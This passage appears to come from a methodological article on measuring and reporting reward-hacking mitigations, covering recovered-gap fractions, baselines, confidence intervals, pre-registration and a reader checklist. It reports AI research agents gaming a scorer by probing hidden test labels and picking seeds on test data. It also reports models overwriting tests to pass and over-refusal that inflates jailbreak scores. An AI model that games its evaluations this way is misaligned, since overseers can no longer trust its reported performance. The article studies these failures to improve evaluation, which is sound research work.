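In the earlier study by Wen and colleagues, agents scored 0.97, compared with 0.23 for human researchers, on one task with one pair of models. The supervisor model had half a billion parameters and the student had four billion. The task was to predict which of two chat answers people prefer.

The agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, so they could choose methods by their results on the test data. Some tried many random seeds, kept the model that happened to score best and used it to train the next one. Some also worked out hidden test labels by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score went up. Wen and colleagues didn't expect these tricks and recommend testing the agents' methods on entirely new data.

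Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, reports results for two of the methods on both mathematics and code. The best method recovered 0.94 of the gap in judging mathematical answers and 0.47 in judging code. The second recovered 0.75 in mathematics but made the student worse on code. It relied on judgments the student could already make without training, which were much poorer for code.

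The trial on Claude Sonnet 4, a production model, produced only a gain within the noise. Anthropic describes the method used there as the agents' most effective one, but according to the full account, it had recovered 0.78 on the small models, not 0.97. The method uses the large model's own preferences to help correct the supervisor's labels, and those preferences turned out to be too weak. Wen and colleagues suspect that they elicited the preferences too crudely, so a better version might still work.

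A recovered fraction of 0.97 means that a method nearly matches the ceiling for particular models, data and training conditions. It doesn't predict the fraction for another model, because the method may depend on a feature that the other model lacks. A mitigation that relies on detecting overwritten tests could have an R of 0.97 on that loophole and no effect on a model that flatters users.

Working directly on the final model avoids this problem. In the August study, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 search for training data to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the safety gap in about 60 hours, while Anthropic's full alignment training closed 72% in the released model. But Sonnet 5 optimized for the same kind of audit that produced both figures, and Chen and colleagues didn't test whether the improvement would survive further reinforcement learning.

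When a developer can't search on the final model, results on several unfamiliar tasks are the best substitute. Chen and colleagues let agents optimize methods on a single prompt injection benchmark. The winning method closed 71% of the gap there and 69% on one new benchmark, but only 2% on another and −12% on a third. Results from only the first two benchmarks would have suggested excellent transfer.

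### Hacking less by solving nothing

Averaging the hack rate and task performance can be misleading, even though both are fractions of a baseline gap. Wu and Tang's results for Phi-4-mini are an example.

Suppose a mitigation made this model produce nothing but empty answers. Its hack rate and solve rate would both be zero, and Wu and Tang's baselines would give:

- R for the hack rate: (0 − 99.9) / (2.5 − 99.9) = 1.03
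- R for task performance: (0 − 1.2) / (15.2 − 1.2) = −0.09

A useless model would average 0.47. Two of the weaker methods that Wu and Tang tested average only 0.29 and 0.32, even though both reduced hacking and improved performance. The useless model scores higher because the unmitigated model solved so little that it had almost no performance to lose.

The strict instruction in Khalifa and colleagues' experiment had nearly this effect. Chen and colleagues saw the same pattern with harmful requests. When agents optimized a single jailbreak benchmark, the methods that made the model refuse too many harmless requests closed 80% of the gap on one benchmark and 95% on another, compared with 29% and 43% for the acceptable methods. In the most extreme case, the model complied with only 6% of harmless requests. Audits for ten kinds of misbehavior also needed a check for incoherent text, because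 the judge rated it as harmless.

A geometric mean would penalize the model with empty answers, because one of its fractions is negative. But a score of zero wouldn't show whether the model had failed at avoiding hacks or at solving problems, and different weights could reverse the ranking of less extreme mitigations. Reporting the two numbers separately avoids both difficulties. A mitigation that is better on both is better overall, but if each is better on one, the choice depends on how much harm a hack does compared with an unsolved problem. The weights in an average would make that comparison implicitly.

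Another option is to set a minimum for one outcome and compare mitigations on the other. Chen and colleagues did this with three tests of general ability, one each for broad knowledge, school mathematics and following instructions. They rejected a method if the trained model's 95% confidence interval on any test was entirely below the untrained model's.

With only 200 or 300 questions per test, a model could lose 11 to 13 points and still pass. The method that closed 96% of the gap for reward hacking lowered the mathematics score by 10 points. Instruction-following scores fell for all ten winning methods, and for five of them the drop was 9.5 to 12 points. As Chen and colleagues acknowledge, the check rules out only a collapse. A stricter check would require the whole interval for the loss to stay within a limit set beforehand, as in a non-inferiority trial.

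### Errors that cancel within one task

Even a single outcome on a single task is scored as an average over many problems, so opposite errors can cancel. *Zero Gap Is Not Restoration* (Hou, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this for benchmark contamination, in which test questions leak into a model's training data and the model memorizes the answers. Some methods try to suppress the memorized answers so that the model performs as it would have without the leak. Researchers usually measure success by the difference between the treated model's average score and a clean model's.

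The net gap between a method and the clean model can be zero even if no question has the right result, because the method may suppress too little on half of the questions and too much on the other half. To detect this, Hou and colleagues estimate the probability of solving each question from 50 answers and compare it with the clean model's probability. They add up the excesses and the shortfalls separately. Subtracting one total from the other gives the net gap, while adding them and dividing by the number of questions gives the average error per question.

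The researchers tested this on Llama-2-7B with 1,319 school mathematics problems, half of which they had deliberately leaked to the model. LNE-blocking is an earlier method, and RailCap is their own. The last row shows what would happen if a method made the model fail every question.

| Method | Too little suppression | Too much suppression | Net gap | Average error | Average error, grouped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
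| None | 35.2 | 2.8 | 32.4 | 37.9 | 32.6 |
| LNE-blocking | 10.4 | 8.4 | 2.1 | 18.8 | 29.3 |
| RailCap | 12.1 | 4.2 | 7.9 | 16.3 | 19.1 |
| Fail every question | 0 | 21.9 | 21.9 | 21.9 | 49.0 |

All figures are in percentage points. LNE-blocking removes 94% of the contamination's effect when judged by the net gap, but only 50% when judged by the average error, because much of its apparent success comes from wrongly suppressing answers the clean model would have given.

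The average error also has a weakness, because a model that fails every question gets a lower error than the model with no mitigation. The clean model never solves almost a quarter of the questions, so the failing model has zero error on those. The last column corrects for this by grouping questions by how often the clean model solves them and giving each group equal weight. Failing every question then becomes the worst strategy, and LNE-blocking removes only 10% of the error. That 10% depends heavily on the weighting, since a group of five questions counts as much as a group of 300.

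The same calculation works for reward hacking, with the loophole-free model in place of the clean one. It would show whether the mitigated model's 3-point shortfall in Task A is the net result of larger losses on some problems and smaller gains on others. That pattern would suggest the mitigation changed what the model learned instead of only blocking the hack.

Unlike the net gap, the average error stays above zero even when two models are equally good, because random differences between answers always count as errors. When Hou and colleagues compared two sets of answers from the same clean model, the average error was 4.1 points with 50 answers per question and 19 points with one. With ten answers, it would be roughly 9 points, more than the whole performance gap in Task A. Separately trained models will differ further. Researchers can measure this background error by comparing two loophole-free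 runs, and should attribute only the error above that level to the mitigation.

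## What a complete report contains

Readers can catch most of the errors described so far if a paper prints the raw results next to the recovered fraction. This takes only a small table, which researchers can lay out before they train any mitigated models.

### A results table for Tasks A and B

Suppose researchers trained five models per condition on each of the two invented tasks. The standard deviation between runs is 1 point for every solve rate. For hack rates in Task A, it is 6 points for the unmitigated models and 3 points for the mitigated models. In Task B, these figures are 2 and 0.7 points. In the table, k is the baseline gap divided by its standard error, and the figures after ± give 95% confidence intervals.

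| Task and outcome | U (5 runs) | L (5 runs) | M (5 runs) | M − U, in points | k | R (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, hack rate | 80% ± 7.4 | 0% in every run | 10% ± 3.7 | −70 ± 8.3 | 30 | 0.875 (0.83 to 0.92) |
| A, task performance | 12% ± 1.0 | 20% ± 1.0 | 17% ± 1.0 | +5 ± 1.4 | 12.6 | 0.625 (0.48 to 0.78) |
| B, hack rate | 6% ± 2.5 | 0% in every run | 1% ± 0.9 | −5 ± 2.6 | 6.7 | 0.83 (0.62 to 0.98) |
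| B, task performance | 17% ± 1.0 | 20% ± 1.0 | 19% ± 1.0 | +2 ± 1.4 | 4.7 | Gap too narrow |

The intervals for R come from Fieller's method. With so few runs, the multiplier q is 2.18 for the solve rates, whose variance is the same in all conditions, and a more cautious 2.78 for the hack rates, whose variance differs between conditions.

The last row has no R because its k is below the cutoff of 5. Fieller's interval would have run from 0.25 to 1.17, which covers anything from a weak mitigation to one that beats a repair. The row still shows that the mitigation helped, since the improvement of 2 points is clearly above zero.

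The intervals for the hack rates assume L is exactly zero because no loophole-free model hacked. This matters little in Task A, where a true L of 1% would raise R only from 0.875 to 0.886. The same L would raise R from 0.83 to 1 in Task B, so a careful report would mention the assumption for that task.

The intervals cover only variation between training runs, so the caption should also give the number of test problems, the number of answers per problem, and the length of training.

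Three sentences of text are enough to accompany the table:

> On Task A, the mitigation lowered the hack rate from 80% to 10% of responses and raised the solve rate from 12% to 17%, compared with 20% for models trained without the loophole (R = 0.625, 95% interval 0.48 to 0.78). On Task B, it lowered the hack rate from 6% to 1% and raised the solve rate from 17% to 19%, but the gap between the baselines was too narrow to calculate R for performance. Each figure is the average of five training runs, and the intervals do not account for variation from the choice of test problems.

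A misleading summary of the same data could read:

> Our mitigation closes 75% of the gap to loophole-free training, improves results consistently across tasks, and reduces reward hacking six- to eightfold.

Every number in it is arithmetically correct, but the 75% is the mean of the four fractions (0.875, 0.625, 0.83 and 0.67), so it mixes hacking with performance and includes the value that the table leaves out. The phrase "consistent gains" obscures the fact that hacking fell by 70 points on one task and by 5 on the other. Models in Task A also still hack in 100 of every 1,000 responses after an eightfold reduction, compared with 10 in Task B after a sixfold reduction.

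### Advice from research on reward hacking

In *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies of language model evaluation and safety, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) single out multipliers like these as a concern. Their example is Thaman's comparison, in which DeepSeek-V3 had an exploit rate of 0.6% and DeepSeek-R1-Zero had a rate of 13.9%, about 23 times as high. If V3's rate had been 1.2%, the multiplier would have halved, but the difference between the models would have shrunk by only 0.6 percentage points. Ulurmak and Kurban therefore recommend reporting the absolute rates next to any multiplier, describing the design of the tasks, and noting that the comparison covers one family of models.

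The survey also lists what a defensible report on reward hacking states. For a mitigation experiment, the items would mean the following:

- The unit of analysis, which is the training run for a claim about the mitigation. The report should also say whether the hack rate is a share of all responses or only of those that pass the tests.
- The opportunity to exploit, such as whether the model could read or overwrite the tests and whether the prompt mentioned them.
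- The number of independent runs in each condition.
- The rule for deciding that a response is a hack.
- Whether the behavior persists once the loophole is closed. A model that still overwrites tests when this earns nothing has learned a habit that a repair to the task won't remove by itself.

For the fourth item, researchers can use a principle from a US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) page on models that cheat in evaluations. A solution counts as cheating if it violates the evaluator's intent, whether or not the model broke an explicit rule or understood what the evaluator wanted. Researchers then don't have to guess at a model's motives, but they still have to write the intent down. A correct solution that also overwrites the tests is a hack under some definitions and not under others, so a report should count such responses separately.

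Ulurmak and Kurban ask for reports on jailbreak defenses to show several outcomes in one table: the rate of harmful answers, usefulness on harmless requests, excessive refusals, the reliability of the judge and the extra computation required. A table of reward hacking mitigation results could include counterparts to the last two, namely the detector's error rates and the extra computation used in training.

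Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, compares reward hacking through changes to a model's weights, selection among its answers and revisions to its prompt. Wahi defines a gap much like Singha's, the optimized score minus true performance, but warns that the gap depends on the score's units and starting point and can't replace reporting the two quantities separately.

Task A shows how the score's units can change the reported reduction. Suppose every passing response is either a hack or a true solution. The unmitigated models then pass 92% of the time and the mitigated ones 27%. Subtracting the solve rates of 12% and 17% gives gaps of 80 and 10 percentage points, a reduction of 87.5%. If the score instead awards 3 points per pass, while performance still counts 1 per solved problem, the same models have gaps of 2.64 and 0.64, a reduction of 76%.

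Wahi gives an example of why both quantities matter. Revising one production prompt raised the share of answers whose reasoning satisfied an automated judge from 23.1% to 80.0%, because the new answers used the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the system's precision in identifying defects did not change. Wahi adds that a study should state what its independent measure of performance covers, because even that measure is imperfect. For the coding task, this means describing the true tests and how many wrong programs they accept.

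### Standards from official bodies

Official guidance recommends error bars and sound comparisons, but it mostly concerns the abilities of finished models. In January 2026, NIST released AI 800-2, a draft guide to automated benchmarks, which NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* presents as a basis for voluntary practices. According to Smith's *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (2026), the draft recommends reporting confidence intervals or standard errors and limiting claims to what a benchmark covers.

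The NIST AI 800-2 draft names two sources of variation, the randomness in a model's answers and the choice of test questions. *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), a letter from researchers at Princeton University, repeats both with approval. Neither source includes differences between separately trained models, so a report on a mitigation could follow this part of the draft and still give an interval that is far too narrow.

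The letter asks NIST to add worst-case results and variation between runs. A run here means one attempt by a finished model at a task, and the researchers made five attempts at each task. Their argument applies equally to training runs, because an average doesn't show whether a system always fails on the same cases or fails unpredictably.

NIST's AI 800-3, published in February 2026, distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider class of questions that the set represents. Each needs its own interval, and NIST demonstrates the statistical models for both on 22 language models and three benchmarks. The same distinction applies to a mitigation report, because a claim about coding problems in general needs a wider interval than a claim about the 113 problems in a particular test.

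*Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, has the most direct statement on baselines. The network consists of public bodies from nine countries and the European Union. *Best Practice* says that baselines such as human performance "should themselves be statistically robust". Treating U and L as exact numbers would violate this recommendation. It also recommends reporting standard errors or intervals, running several trials per question, and searching the transcripts for exploited loopholes.

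However, the document excludes the interpretation of results and evaluations of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, which is what a hack rate measures. A footnote mentions that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. For a mitigation, internal validity means that the mitigation caused the difference between M and U, and external validity means that the result holds for other loopholes and models.

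Official guidance is still growing. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), published on November 24, is a new draft open for comment until February 22. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the US administration's name for AI, and uplift is how much AI improves what people can do. Measuring it requires comparing people who have AI's help with people who don't, much as R requires an unmitigated baseline.

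Current practice falls well short of this advice. Ulurmak and Kurban cite a review of 445 articles about benchmarks, only 16% of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) found that 21 of 28 reported results on fairness in hiring had no measure of variability.

Missing settings are even more common. *EVALUATION CARDS* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) analyzed about 102,000 published results and found that 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one setting needed to reproduce the result. When several organizations reported the same measurement, their scores differed by more than the paper's 5% threshold about half the time. This is another reason to train new baselines instead of copying them from an earlier paper.

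### What to fix before seeing the results

With two tasks, two outcomes and four measures of effect, researchers have up to 16 figures to choose from for the headline. If they write down their choice beforehand, they won't be tempted to pick the most flattering one. The International Network calls this kind of advance registration best practice and lists a draft report of results as one of the things to prepare. For a mitigation, that draft can be the table above with empty cells.

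Success criteria also need to be set before any results arrive. *MERCI Cards* (2026), an evaluation framework for high-stakes uses of language models, asks for minimum scores in advance so that nobody can choose a threshold to fit the results. The MERCI team set no minimums in its own trial and reported this as a finding.

In Task A, the mitigated models solve 3 points fewer problems than the loophole-free ones, with an interval from 1.6 to 4.4. The mitigation passes if the largest acceptable loss is 5 points but fails if it is 4. Both limits sound reasonable, so a researcher who sets the limit after seeing the interval can choose whether the mitigation passes.

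A plan for Tasks A and B could contain these commitments:

- U and L are averages over five models each, trained for the same number of steps on the same problems. The only difference is that the scoring program ignores the model's own test function in the loophole-free version.
- The main outcome is the hack rate with the loophole open. A successful mitigation must also keep the loss in task performance below 4 points, measured with the loophole closed, with the whole interval below that limit.
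- A task with k below 5 gets five more runs per baseline, once. If k is still below 5, the paper gives the raw results and leaves the task out of any average of R.
- Values of R below 0 or above 1 stay as they are, in the table and in every average. If an interval lies entirely above 1, the researchers compare the prompts, rewards and training data of the two conditions before they credit the mitigation.
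- Runs that collapse count like any others.

The third commitment limits researchers to adding baseline runs once, because those who keep adding them until k passes the cutoff will tend to stop when chance has made the gap look wide. In Task B, doubling the baseline runs would raise k for performance from 4.7 to 6.7 if the gap and the spread stayed the same. A smaller gap in the combined runs would be a reason to give up on R for that task rather than add more runs.

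The researchers can fill in the U, L and k columns before training any mitigated model, so they know which cells will contain an R value before they know any of those values.

Plans should also cover tuning, because many mitigations have settings, such as the size of a penalty, that researchers adjust until the results look good. The International Network recommends tuning these settings on different data from the data used for the final results, and calls failing to do so one of the most common and consequential mistakes. As a rule of thumb, it suggests reserving 20% to 30% of the questions for the final test. The final models also need new random seeds.

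If the models discover a second loophole halfway through training, the researchers should investigate it even though their plan didn't cover it, and say in the report that the analysis was unplanned. Reuel and colleagues likewise propose a framework in which evaluators register their planned comparisons and decision criteria, then record any deviations.

### Checks for readers of other papers

A reader can go through the following checks in order. The first two cover the raw rates, and the others are hard to do without them.

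| | Question | Sign that something is wrong | Number to ask for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | What do 0 and 1 stand for? | The paper describes the ceiling only as "ideal" or "safe" | U and L for each outcome |
| 2 | How much hacking is left? | The paper gives only fractions or multipliers | M in percent |
| 3 | Is the gap wide enough? | R is far outside 0 to 1, or one task dominates the average | L − U and its standard error |
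| 4 | How many models did the researchers train? | The intervals are very narrow, and the only sample size is thousands of responses | The result of each training run |
| 5 | Can the model still do the task? | The solve rate is missing or includes hacked solutions | The solve rate with the loophole closed, in all three conditions |
| 6 | Who decided what was a hack? | The detector used in training also produced the final hack rate | The detector's error rates for each condition, from a hand-checked sample |
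| 7 | How did the researchers choose this result? | The paper reports the best of many versions | The number of versions tried, and the result after retraining the chosen one |

If a paper omits the loophole-free result but gives the other figures, readers can calculate it by rearranging the formula for R:

L = U + (M − U) / R

For performance in Task A, this gives 12 + 5/0.625 = 20%. If a value is below 0% or above 100% and rounding doesn't explain it, the paper used a different formula or one of its numbers is wrong.

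When a paper does give L, a reader can use the same calculation to learn how the researchers averaged. In the earlier example with three seeds in Task B, averaging the fraction over seeds gave an R of 0.98. From the average solve rates of 17% and 19%, a reader would calculate an L of 17 + 2/0.98 = 19.0%. The loophole-free models solved 20%, about one percentage point more, so the 0.98 did not come from the average solve rates.
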